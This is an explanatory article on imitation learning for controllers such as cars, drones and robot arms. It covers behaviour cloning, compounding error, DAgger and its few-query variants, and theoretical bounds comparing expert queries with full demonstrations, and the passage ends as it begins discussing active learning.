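# Improving imitation-learned controllers with few human queries

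## Behaviour cloning, DAgger and what counts as a query

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns to control something (a car, a robot arm, a character in a video game) from examples of an expert doing the task. It suits tasks that people can do easily but would struggle to write rules for, such as choosing a steering angle from the view through the windscreen. A controller trained on good driving will still sometimes drive badly, and it has seen almost no examples of how to recover. A person can provide those examples by correcting it, but this takes time and attention, so it matters how few corrections are enough.

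Keeping a car in its lane is a sequential decision problem. At each of T steps, the car is in some state, such as a foot left of centre with a bend coming up, and the controller picks an action, here a steering angle, which affects the next state. The learned rule that maps observations to actions is the policy. The expert, which can be a person, a planning program or a stronger model, supplies the correct actions. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. The expert drives some complete runs, called full demonstrations, a recorder stores each state with the expert's action, and an ordinary supervised-learning method fits a policy to those pairs. Dean Pomerleau built the classic example in the late 1980s, a small neural network that steered Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle from coarse camera images.

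### Compounding error

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a video-game version of the problem. A person drives a simulated car, linear regression fits steering angles to screenshots, and the resulting policy soon drives off the road. The failure isn't due to the linear model, which is adequate for this task, or to overfitting, since the error on held-out data is close to the training error. Even a very large set of demonstrations doesn't prevent it.

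One mistake makes the next more likely, a problem called compounding error. Any learned policy will eventually steer slightly wrong. The car is then off centre, where the picture looks unlike most of the training pictures, so the policy is less reliable and errs again. Soon the car is near the edge of the road, where the expert hardly ever went, and the policy has no examples of how to get back. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem with braking. A human driver who is braking usually keeps braking for the next instant, so a policy that takes its own last action as an input learns that braking predicts braking. If it brakes once by mistake, it then keeps braking.

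Two inequalities put a size on the damage. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1 (say, 1 whenever the car is out of its lane), and write J(π) for the expected total cost of policy π over T steps and J(π*) for the expert's. Let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured on the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the task's length:

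J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε. After that mistake, it may fail to recover for up to T remaining steps, with a penalty of 1 for each. Multiplying these gives roughly T²ε. Some problems do produce this quadratic growth, so no proof can remove it in general.

The other inequality applies to a policy whose error is ε on the states that it visits itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed that in this case

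J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. To see why, imagine that the policy drives for the first t steps and the expert takes the wheel for the rest. Giving the policy one more step changes the expected total only when its action at that step differs from the expert's, and then by at most u. Adding up all T steps gives uTε.

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the behaviour-cloning bound allows an extra cost of 10 and the own-states bound allows 0.2, out of a possible 100. This fiftyfold gap overstates the advantage of interaction, because the two bounds measure ε on different states. A policy that errs once in a thousand on the expert's well-centred states may err far more often on the states it reaches itself. The own-states bound stays below 10 as long as the error on those states is under 0.05. That is fifty times the 0.001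 assumed above, but behaviour cloning does not guarantee that the error stays below it.

Later papers call u recoverability and write it as μ. In a wide lane, an expert who takes over after one bad turn of the wheel can return to the centre within a few steps, so u is small however long the trip. On a mountain road with no barrier, one bad turn can end the run, so u is about as large as T and the advantage over T²ε disappears. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues similarly contrast driving, where experts can usually recover, with an absorbing "bad" state, which nobody can leave. They prove that with recoverability, an interactive learner has a better worst case than any learner limited to demonstrations.

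Both inequalities treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between "left" and "right" better than a steering angle, since a learned angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. With continuous actions, the worst case is much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations has an error that grows exponentially with task length, even though the system damps out disturbances by itself. Some remedies need no further queries to the expert. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations, and plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations spread widely enough over the possible states.

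The risk of compounding error depends on the problem, and Spencer and colleagues sort problems into three kinds by this risk. In the easy kind, the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert exactly and data are plentiful, so cloning recovers the expert. They found that the benchmarks then in common use were of this kind. In the hard kind, the policy can't match the expert and will reach states the expert never visits, and only further interaction with the expert reduces the growth in error from T² to T. In the middle kind, which they guess is common in practice, the demonstrations cover every state the policy will reach, but thinly. A simulator and some reweighting of the old demonstrations can then replace new expert answers. Because human queries help little on easy problems, a query method's benchmark results depend partly on which kind of problem the benchmark poses.

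### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011 to get correct actions for the states the policy itself reaches. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. The expert drives, as in behaviour cloning, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording.
2. The current policy drives, and the car goes wherever that policy takes it, including towards the verge.
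3. For every state on that run, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The answer goes into the record and has no effect on the car.
4. The learner adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds. The policy that does best in validation is the result.

If the car keeps creeping left, the second round produces many pictures from the left edge of the lane, each labelled "steer right". Keeping the old data stops the next policy from losing what the previous one did well.

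The general version has a mixing parameter, β, which can change from round to round. At each step, the expert's action controls the car with probability β and the policy's action controls it otherwise, but the expert labels every state. The list above is the special case where β is 1 in the first round and 0 afterwards. A slower schedule might halve β each round. Mixing is used because the first policies are poor and get into situations that a better policy would never meet, so labels collected there are partly wasted. The proof only requires that the average of β over the rounds shrinks to zero.

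That proof uses online learning, the study of learners that make a choice each round and then see the resulting loss. The losses can change from round to round, even adversarially. A learner's regret is the gap between its average loss and the average loss of the best single choice in hindsight, and a no-regret method is one whose regret shrinks to zero over time. Ross and colleagues treated imitation as online learning by defining the loss in round i as the disagreement with the expert on the states that policy i visits. Training on all the data so far is then Follow-the-Leader, a standard online method that is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point).

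Each policy's loss in its own round is its error on the states it visits. Because regret vanishes, the average of these errors ends up close to ε_N, the error of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds. At least one policy does no worse than this average, so it has the small error on its own states that the uTε bound requires. Its total cost is therefore at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant. With unlimited runs in each round, the number of rounds required is roughly proportional to uT.

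This guarantee has two limits. First, the error ε_N may be large if no policy of the chosen kind can fit all those states. As Bagnell explains, either the supervised problem becomes too hard or a good policy turns up along the way. Second, the guarantee requires many labels. With only a few runs per round, the basic argument requires on the order of T² runs to bring the excess error on the policy's own states down to about 1/T, and the expert labels all T steps of each run. For T = 100 that is about a million labels, ignoring constants. Ross and colleagues thought a sharper analysis could cut the runs to about order T, or some ten thousand labels, but none of this shows that a few hundred would be enough.

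### The 2011 experiments

Ross and Bagnell had tried two earlier interactive methods on a kart-racing game and a platform game, and the 2011 paper tested DAgger on the same games.

In Super Tux Kart, the expert was a person with a joystick. The policy was a linear rule that read a shrunken screen image and updated the steering five times a second. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled states. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Bagnell puts its failure rate at three to four falls per lap. SMILe, one of the 2010 methods, gradually shifts control from the expert to a mixture of learned policies. It still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. Fifteen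 rounds is about 15,000 state labels, or about 50 minutes of steering at five labels a second.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Each round added 5,000 labelled states, again for 20 rounds, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Behaviour cloning stagnated here too, because the planner always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy therefore had no example of what to do when pressed up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. With β set to zero after the first round, DAgger reached 2,980. Halving β each round gave 3,030, perhaps because the planner's occasional moves got Mario unstuck and so produced more varied data. This is weak evidence for mixing, since the difference is small and 3,030 was the best result from nine decay rates. DAgger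 improved clearly more slowly when β shrank by only a tenth each round.

Both games used linear policies, which suits DAgger because a linear policy is too rigid to copy the expert everywhere. The same paper also tests handwriting recognition, where the policy reads a word letter by letter and sees its own previous guess. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% character accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier predictions, so there was less drift for DAgger to correct.

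DAgger may not help when drift isn't the problem. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) covers two animal-tracking tasks on which cloned policies scored 0%. The researchers collected 50 runs per task with β = 0.1, using a program to supply the correct actions. The retrained policies also scored 0% and placed no markers in 60 test runs. The researchers conclude that the tasks were too hard for the policy to begin with. Fifty runs per task is thin support for such a firm conclusion, though a policy that never places a marker doesn't seem to be failing because of drift. DAgger is still in use after fifteen years, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) restates it for agents built on language models.

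### What DAgger asks of a person

A planning program can label 100,000 states, but people find even a few minutes of labelling awkward, only partly because of the amount. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used DAgger to teach a small camera drone to avoid trees, with a human pilot as the expert. The policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on the flight.

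This was hard to do well. The pilot could easily choose left or right, but could not judge how far to turn without seeing the drone respond, and tended to turn too much. A policy that copies exaggerated turns gets worse quickly, so the team added a line on the screen to show roughly where the pilot's command would have sent the drone. The pilot was also always reacting to the policy's flying, so the correct action came late. The team therefore had the pilot label the video afterwards at a third of its speed, which meant a minute of flight took three minutes to label. Labelling every state the policy visits would also include the states just before a crash, but the pilot could take over or force a landing, so the data left out the most dangerous states. The guarantee then holds only if the learner can find a policy that stays within the safe region.

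After three rounds indoors, the pilot no longer had to step in on any of the 11 training layouts. The drone averaged about 50 metres between failures in open parkland, while the pilot had flown over 220 metres of demonstrations without hitting a tree.

Mixing in the expert's actions doesn't make the person's job easier either. When control switches between the policy and the expert, the system can oscillate, which *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) identifies as a reason people struggle to give good corrections.

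### Kinds of query

Most later methods change what the expert is asked for, or when. In this field, a query can mean any request to the expert, and what the expert must do varies a good deal between requests. The gate is the rule that decides when control or a question passes to the expert.

| Way of asking | Who chooses the moment | What the expert supplies | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every state | No one; every visited state counts | The correct action for each state | State label |
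| Label selected states | The learning system | The correct action for the chosen states | State label |
| Human-gated takeover | The person watching | Control of the car for a stretch | Takeover, or state-action pairs within it |
| Robot-gated takeover | The learning system | Control of the car for a stretch, on request | Takeover, or state-action pairs within it |
| Comparison of two runs | Usually the learning system | A judgement of which run went better | Comparison |

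Labelling only selected states follows the same procedure as DAgger but omits most of the labels. If the car spends 95% of a lap comfortably in its lane, labels from those stretches probably add little. The hard part is picking the other 5% without already knowing the right actions.

In a takeover, the person's actions move the car, so they can see the effect of what they do. Steering back into the lane this way is much more natural than moving a joystick that doesn't control the car. The best-known human-gated version is HG-DAgger, by Michael Kelly and colleagues, in which the expert can take full control at any time. For this to work, the person has to watch the whole run. When they step in also varies. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the person as tolerating some accumulated error, so a patient supervisor takes over later than a nervous one, and the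 data include more of the policy's bad driving. A long takeover becomes more like a demonstration, because after a few seconds the car is back where the expert would have put it.

Robot-gated takeover lets the person look away until the system requests help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, cite ThriftyDAgger, which requests help in states that look novel (several copies of the policy disagree) or risky (the estimated chance of finishing the task is low). If those estimates are wrong, the system requests help too late or too often.

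Unlike the other queries, a comparison of two runs gives the learner no action to copy, because the person says which lap was better but not what the steering should have been. The answers are usually used to train a reward model, which learns to score behaviour, and reinforcement learning then tries to maximise that score. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, but the person may not need any driving skill to make it.

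The choice of unit can reverse a result. In a 1,000-state lap, labelling every state takes 1,000 labels, and a selective rule might need only 50. A human-gated method might record three takeovers of 40 states each, which a paper could report as 3 queries, 120 labelled states or one whole lap of supervision. The human-gated method appears to need far less human input than the selective rule by the first count, but more by the other two. None of these counts measures effort directly.

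Few-query methods also have to beat two baselines, label-everything DAgger and training on more full demonstrations, and beating one does not mean beating the other. Label-everything DAgger queries the expert about the right states, but it queries all of them. Full demonstrations take less effort per state, because the expert just drives, but the policy may already handle most of those states. The cost ratio, C, is the cost of one interactive state label divided by the cost of one state-action pair from a full demonstration. For the forest drone's slowed-down replay, C is about 3 when cost is measured in the pilot's time. If a rule cuts DAgger's labels from 10,000 to 1,000, those 1,000 labels still take about as much pilot time as 3,000 pairs of ordinary flying, so the rule also has to beat a policy trained on 3,000 extra pairs.

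*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) compares corrections with full demonstrations on a current system, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained policy that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions) controlling robot hands. The team started with 200 demonstrations and added either corrections or more demonstrations. At totals of 250 and 300 episodes, the policies trained with corrections succeeded more often across the four tasks that allowed a takeover. The team calls its method DAgger, as many robotics papers now do, but the operator took control from a point shortly before each failure and labelled nothing while the policy was in control. Each recovery counts as one episode in the budget, the same as a full demonstration, however long either one took.

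## Proofs on whether interactive queries beat full demonstrations

The T²ε and uTε bounds depend on the policy's error rate, which nobody knows in advance. To decide whether an expert should drive more laps or answer more questions, someone needs to know how good the policy will be after a given amount of either. Since 2020, theorists have proved several results on how far the learned policy's expected total reward falls below the expert's for a fixed amount of expert data. This gap is the policy's shortfall. Reward is the reverse of the cost used in the older bounds, so a car might earn 1 for every step it spends in its lane. R is the maximum reward for a single run, which is T in this example.

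### The worst case for lookup tables

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares two learners in a very simple setting, with finitely many states and a policy that is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state at each step. The first learner receives N full demonstrations. The second receives no data in advance, but it takes part in N runs, asks the expert for the correct action in the states it visits, and can change its policy as it goes. The second learner can do everything the first can, because following the expert's answers throughout a run reproduces a demonstration.

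Even so, its worst case is no better. For any interactive learner, there is some problem on which the shortfall is at least about

|S|T²/N

where |S| is the number of states. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate on every problem with a deterministic expert, meaning one who always does the same thing in the same situation. With 50 states and 100 steps, ignoring constants, it takes 500,000 runs to guarantee a shortfall of 1 point out of 100, and asking questions doesn't lower that number.

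Behaviour cloning copies the expert in every state that appears in the demonstrations, so it can err only in states they miss. Suppose a state comes up at a given step with probability q. All N demonstrations miss it with probability at most (1 − q)^N, so it adds at most q(1 − q)^N to the error rate, which is never more than 1/N. This contribution is small because common states almost certainly appear in the demonstrations and very rare ones seldom come up later. Summing over the states gives an error rate of at most |S|/N, and substituting this for ε in the T²ε bound gives a guarantee of |S|T²/N for behaviour cloning.

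Questions don't help in the worst case because the learner can only ask about states it reaches, and N runs don't reach every state. In the states it misses, it knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads, so it has to guess. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a problem in which these guesses cause compounding errors. Their result is stronger than Ross and Bagnell's earlier examples of quadratic growth, which assumed a policy that errs at a given rate. Behaviour cloning solves Ross and Bagnell's example perfectly after one demonstration.

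Unlike querying the expert, having a good simulator improves the worst case for lookup tables. If the learner knows exactly how actions change the state, a method called MIMIC-MD brings the worst case down to about |S|T^1.5/N, which is ten times better when T is 100. It copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what to do, and elsewhere it chooses its behaviour to make its runs statistically similar to the recorded ones.

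This worst case includes problems in which one mistake ruins the whole run. The recoverability assumption rules these out, and its formal version needs two quantities. V(s) is the reward the expert can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if action a comes first and the expert acts from then on. A problem is μ-recoverable if

V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ μ

for every state, action and step. If a bad turn of the wheel puts the car out of its lane for two steps before the expert can bring it back, μ is 2. This is the assumption under which Rajaraman and colleagues found an advantage for interaction in their 2021 follow-up.

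### Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss

A lookup table learns nothing about one state from another, whereas a neural network generalises. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra covered more general policies in 2024, and their result looks even worse for interaction. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, restate it for a learner that chooses among B candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's. The expert is deterministic. The learner does behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss, which charges log(1/p) whenever the policy gave probability p to the action that the expert took. After N demonstrations, its shortfall is at most roughly

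R log B / N

The number of steps doesn't appear in this bound at all.

A short argument shows why, at least when all the candidate policies are deterministic. Let p be the probability that a candidate disagrees with the expert somewhere along an expert run. The candidate matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, so among B candidates, it is unlikely that any with p much above log B / N matches them all. Behaviour cloning chooses a candidate that does, because the logarithmic loss is infinite for the rest. The chosen policy gets the same reward as the expert on any run where the two agree throughout. It therefore loses reward on at most a fraction p of runs, and at most R on each, which gives a bound of about R log B / N. The older T²ε argument counts T chances to make a mistake but does not account for the T steps of evidence in every demonstration.

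This bound is consistent with the |S|T²/N rate because B can depend on the task's length. A lookup table with A possible actions and a separate entry for each state and step has A^(|S|T) versions, so log B is |S|T log A. When R equals T, the bound becomes |S|T² log A / N, which matches the lookup-table rate apart from the factor of log A. If a single network drives at every step, log B doesn't have this factor of T, so the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T² when each step can earn a point.

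Foster, Block and Misra also proved that, in the worst case, any interactive learner needs as many annotated runs as behaviour cloning needs demonstrations. This count includes only runs in which the learner asks something, so practising on its own does not reduce the number it needs.

The result depends heavily on three assumptions. The most important, called realizability, is that the learner can represent the expert exactly. DAgger succeeded at Super Tux Kart with a linear policy that could not represent the player's steering, so its success there doesn't contradict the result. The expert must also be deterministic, which rules out a person who takes the same bend slightly differently on each lap. Finally, the result counts each run the same whether the expert answers one question about it or T questions, which puts methods that ask only a few at a large disadvantage.

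### Counting labels instead of runs

Li and Zhang also assume that the learner can represent the expert, but they count differently. Each demonstrated state-action pair has a cost of 1, and each interactive label has a cost of C, which they assume is at least 1.

STAGGER is DAgger with one label per run. The current policy controls a whole run, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, the expert gives the correct action for that state, and the learner updates before the next run. The algorithm does not try to skip states where the answer is obvious. Asking for all T labels on a run before updating would be wasteful, because the learner could not use the early labels to decide where to go next. In the theory, this delay multiplies the number of labels needed by another factor of T.

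The learner in the proof keeps a weight on every candidate policy and multiplies it by the probability that the candidate gave to the expert's answer. If the candidates are deterministic, each answer eliminates all those that would have acted differently. At every step of a run, the learner draws a candidate according to these weights and takes its action. The expert's own policy is always among the survivors, which keeps the total logarithmic loss over all rounds below log B. After N labels, the average error on the states the learner visits is therefore at most about log B / N. Multiplying by μT, as in the original DAgger bound, gives a shortfall of at most

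μT log B / N

plus a small term for bad luck. The final policy picks one of the policies from the N rounds at random at the start of each run.

N labels use a budget of CN. The same budget covers CN/T full demonstration runs, which gives behaviour cloning a bound of RT log B / (CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is below R/μ. Li and Zhang require C to be well below R/μ, which is sensible because both bounds leave out constants.

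Suppose that T and R are both 100, μ is 2, log B is 20 (about 500 million candidate policies), and the target shortfall is 1. STAGGER's bound is then 2 × 100 × 20 = 4,000 labels. The behaviour-cloning bound is 100 × 20 = 2,000 demonstrations, or 200,000 state-action pairs. Labelling takes less total effort as long as one label takes less effort than 50 pairs. At the forest drone's C of about 3, the 4,000 labels take as much effort as about 12,000 pairs, or 120 demonstrations.

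However, 4,000 labels need 4,000 runs, twice as many as behaviour cloning uses. Li and Zhang don't count the effort of these runs. That is fair in a simulator, but on a real road somebody has to sit in the car while a half-trained policy drives it. Labelling may also take more work than it seems to. C can stay small if the expert can answer from a single picture, but if they have to watch the run up to the chosen state, which takes 50 steps on average, the whole advantage is gone.

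Both figures are also upper bounds on the data needed to reach the target under the assumptions. Either method may need far less, so a fiftyfold gap between the bounds doesn't imply a fiftyfold gap in practice.

Li and Zhang's own experiments suggest a much smaller advantage for interactive queries. They used four simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with runs of 1,000 steps and trained neural networks as the experts. STAGGER labelled one state per run, while behaviour cloning received consecutive states from the expert's runs. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks. The gains were smaller on the two easier robots, Ant and Hopper. On Walker, Li and Zhang think interaction would still be worthwhile at a C of about 3.

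Even this saving may partly reflect how the data were collected. In a later comparison on the same robots, the budget was 400 labels for Ant and Hopper and 1,200 for the other two. Since a run lasts 1,000 steps, behaviour cloning had less than half a demonstration on Ant and Hopper and little more than one on the others. Neighbouring states in a run are much alike, whereas STAGGER's labels came from hundreds of separate runs. Some of its advantage could come from this variety rather than from asking about the learner's own mistakes. Taking one random state from each of many expert runs would be a useful control. Li and Zhang also acknowledge that their proofs cover only discrete actions, while these robots have continuous ones.

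### Combining demonstrations with queries

Most projects begin with some demonstrations, so few have to choose between the two kinds of data. WARM-STAGGER, also by Li and Zhang, discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any demonstration, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two separate guarantees. In the demonstration part, a larger number can replace B, but Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this technical weakness. The interactive part improves because fewer candidates remain. If the demonstrations in the example above cut log B from 20 to 5, the number of labels would drop from 4,000 to 1,000.

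Combining full demonstrations with interactive queries sometimes works far better than using either alone. Li and Zhang constructed a problem to show this, in which an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. Even the expert occasionally slips onto a safe slope beside the path. The right action there leads back up, and a wrong one leads to a rest area. An agent that doesn't know the way out of the rest area stays there for the remainder of the run.

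Behaviour cloning does badly because the expert never enters the rest area and so never shows how to leave it. To avoid getting stuck there, the policy has to learn the right action for nearly every spot on the slope. STAGGER learns the path slowly because its first, untrained policies fall off the cliff almost at once and so cover very little of the path. WARM-STAGGER learns the path from a few demonstrations, strays into the rest area, and queries the expert once there.

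For large problems of this kind, about |S|/T demonstrations and a constant number of queries are enough to match the expert, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The total annotation effort is about |S| + C. Behaviour cloning can use on the order of |S|T, and STAGGER on the order of C|S|T, and still have a shortfall proportional to T. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and C = 3, combining demonstrations and queries takes about 1,000, compared with about 100,000 for behaviour cloning and 300,000 for STAGGER.

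In a simulated version with 200 states on the path and 1,000 on the slope, behaviour cloning performed poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope. WARM-STAGGER still had to use queries to learn the path when it started with 200 demonstrated state-action pairs, or two runs' worth, but when it started with 800 it clearly outperformed both alternatives for the same annotation effort.

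The cliff problem is artificial, but its split between demonstrations and queries seems plausible for real robots. Demonstrations teach the part of the task where a beginner's mistakes would be fatal, and queries cover the harmless situations that the expert never gets into. The MuJoCo results are less dramatic. When a label cost the same as a demonstrated pair, WARM-STAGGER was about as good as STAGGER and somewhat better on Ant. When a label cost twice as much, it came out ahead on all four robots, provided that the share of the budget spent on demonstrations (an eighth, a quarter or a half) was well chosen. A team with only one budget to spend would have to guess that share beforehand.

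### When the learner cannot represent the expert

All these guarantees assume that some candidate policy matches the expert exactly, which a small network trained to imitate a large one usually can't do. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) found a benefit of interaction in this case that is unrelated to the length of the task (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*).

Their learner only has to represent the expert's value function, the Q(s, a) from the definition of recoverability, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, a driver might reach a fork where both roads are equally good and choose between them according to the advertisement on a nearby billboard. A network that copies the driver's policy has to read the billboard, while one that represents the value function only has to rate both roads the same. Viano and colleagues give a family of problems in which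 any set of policies that covers all the experts must be exponentially large, but a two-dimensional class of value functions is enough for the whole family.

The difficulty is that the learner never sees any rewards, so it cannot measure Q. Their algorithm, OVI, gets round this with an identity that also lies behind the uTε bound:

shortfall = the sum over all steps of the expected value of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, policy's action)

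The states s are those the learned policy visits, and Q is the expert's true value function. The true function could be any of OVI's candidates, so OVI searches for a policy that does well under all of them. If the gap in value between the policy's actions and the expert's is small under the least favourable candidate, it is also small under the true function.

OVI learns a policy for one time step after another. For step t, it runs the policies it has learned for the earlier steps, collects a batch of states and asks the expert what to do in each. It then alternates between two updates. The first picks the candidate Q that gives the current policy's actions the lowest value relative to the expert's. The second shifts the policy towards actions with high values under this Q, multiplying each action's probability by e^(ηQ(s, a)) and rescaling, where η is a small step size. The average of the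 policies from all these updates becomes the policy for step t. Learning in this order keeps the states fixed while the policy for step t changes, because the states the learner reaches at that step depend only on its earlier actions.

The number of expert labels that OVI needs for a shortfall of ε is at most on the order of

T⁵R⁴ log A · log M / ε⁴

with further logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions and M is the number of candidate value functions. (Here ε is the target shortfall, not an error rate.) The size of the policy class doesn't appear. As a guide to how many questions to ask, though, the bound is useless. With T and R at 100 and a target of 1, it comes to 10¹⁸ labels before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reuses old labels and brings this down to about T³R²/ε², or 10¹⁰, but its number of runs still grows like the original bound. The theorem is interesting because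 it shows that learning of this kind is possible at a cost that doesn't depend on the size of the policy class.

Demonstrations alone can't do this in general. Viano and colleagues constructed two-step problems with only two candidate value functions in which the number of demonstrations needed still grows with the number of states. On these problems, OVI succeeds with one query outside the states the expert visits. In another example, with three states, a learner that chooses actions purely by their values falls short by at least a quarter of a point, however many demonstrations it gets. Two actions look equally good to it, but the expert only takes one. The learner sometimes takes the other, which leads to a state where it has never seen the expert act.

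The value function can't be replaced by something simpler still, such as the reward function. Knowing which states are rewarding doesn't tell the learner which actions lead to them, and even an interactive learner may then need a number of runs that grows with the number of states. Viano and colleagues summarise what is possible for tasks of more than one step:

| What the learner can represent | Efficient with demonstrations only? | Efficient with queries? |
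|---|---|---|
| The expert's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The expert's value function | Not in general | Yes |
| The reward function | Not in general | Not in general |

Demonstrations can be enough in the middle row too if the expert's runs happen to cover the state space well, but the authors don't think this condition is easy to meet.

The experiments used four small control tasks, including CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners also had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 units each. Methods without interaction received 10 expert runs, while interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert labels along the learner's own runs. With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger both did well on every task. Both got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI did best at every size and still performed well with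 2 units per layer. SPOIL, an earlier method that learns values from demonstrations alone, also generally got worse faster than OVI.

Each setting was run with 50 random seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain the results. The comparison with DAgger is the most informative because DAgger also had interactive labels but still failed once the network was too small. Combining labels with values worked. However, the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all time steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The expert was also a network that can answer without human effort, and labeling whole runs over ten rounds takes far more than ten queries.

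OVI and DAgger also learn different things. In a synthetic problem with a huge number of equally good policies, OVI reached the expert's reward much sooner than DAgger, but its runs never resembled the expert's. That is fine if only the reward matters, but less suitable for someone who wants a car to drive the way they do.

### Continuous actions

The favourable results for behaviour cloning assume that the policy agrees with the expert exactly on most runs, which a policy that outputs steering angles almost never does. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of learning a function from numbers between 0 and 1 to actions, where the action can't change faster than the input. From n perfect examples, a learner can reduce its error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its answer still differs from the expert's with probability 1. In the argument behind R log B / N, p is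 then 1, so the bound guarantees nothing better than a policy that may lose all its reward.

Their main theorem also gives a rate for the exponential growth of error in systems that damp out disturbances. A learner can make its error on the expert's states small, but when the policy runs by itself for T steps, its error is larger by a factor of at least 1.05^T, up to a constant, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

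The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A smooth policy that imitates well on the demonstrated states makes one of the systems unstable, and small errors then grow at every step. The learner could avoid this if it knew the dynamics, so here too a good model would make up for the missing information.

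In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further off course. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better even without committing to several actions at a time. Applying no control gave larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and it ended with smaller errors than every learned policy.

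The theorem also covers methods that first infer a reward function, and adding the same random noise to the policy in every state doesn't help. If the system is unstable to begin with, no kind of policy avoids exponential growth in the worst case. So the logarithmic-loss proof doesn't show that behaviour cloning needs no help from interaction on most robots.

That proof formally applies to policies that round actions into bins, as many large robot policies do, because they can match the expert's bin exactly. But rounding introduces an error at every step. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that this error remains even when the policy fits the data perfectly, and that it can compound over a long task. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that it can grow exponentially.

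These results don't prove that a few queries would solve the problem. The lower bounds apply to learners without further interaction, so they don't establish how many answers an interactive learner would need, and STAGGER's guarantee covers only discrete actions. There are also remedies to try first that take less expert effort. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that committing to sufficiently long sequences of actions keeps the learned policy stable, provided the system is stable without control. It also analyses adding noise to the controls during some of the expert's runs. The noise pushes the car slightly off course and the expert steers it back, so the recording contains small recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack. Because the expert is still just driving, each recorded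 pair takes about as much effort as in a normal demonstration. Plain behaviour cloning is therefore a weak baseline for evaluating query methods in continuous control.

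## Proofs on how many queries a learner needs before it can stop asking

STAGGER queries the expert about one random state per run, even if the answer is already obvious. A learner that could recognise such states would save the expert some work, and it could stop querying once only such states remained. The simplest way to stop is to set a budget. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), for example, ends training after a fixed number of queries or steps. A budget limits the expert's work but doesn't guarantee a good final policy, and several theorists have tried to guarantee both.

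### Borrowing from active learning

Supervised learning already has a theory of choosing questions, called active learning. The learner has plenty of unlabelled examples and tries to request as few labels as possible. Suppose the expert steers right whenever the car is more than some unknown distance left of centre. With labels for random positions, the learner needs about 1/ε of them to reach an error rate of ε. If it always asks about the middle of the range that could still contain the unknown distance, each answer halves that range, and about log(1/ε) labels are enough. For an error rate of one in a thousand, that means 10 labels instead of about 1,000. David Cohn and colleagues published a general version in 1994. Their learner goes through the examples one by one and asks for a label only when two rules that fit all the earlier answers would label the new example differently.

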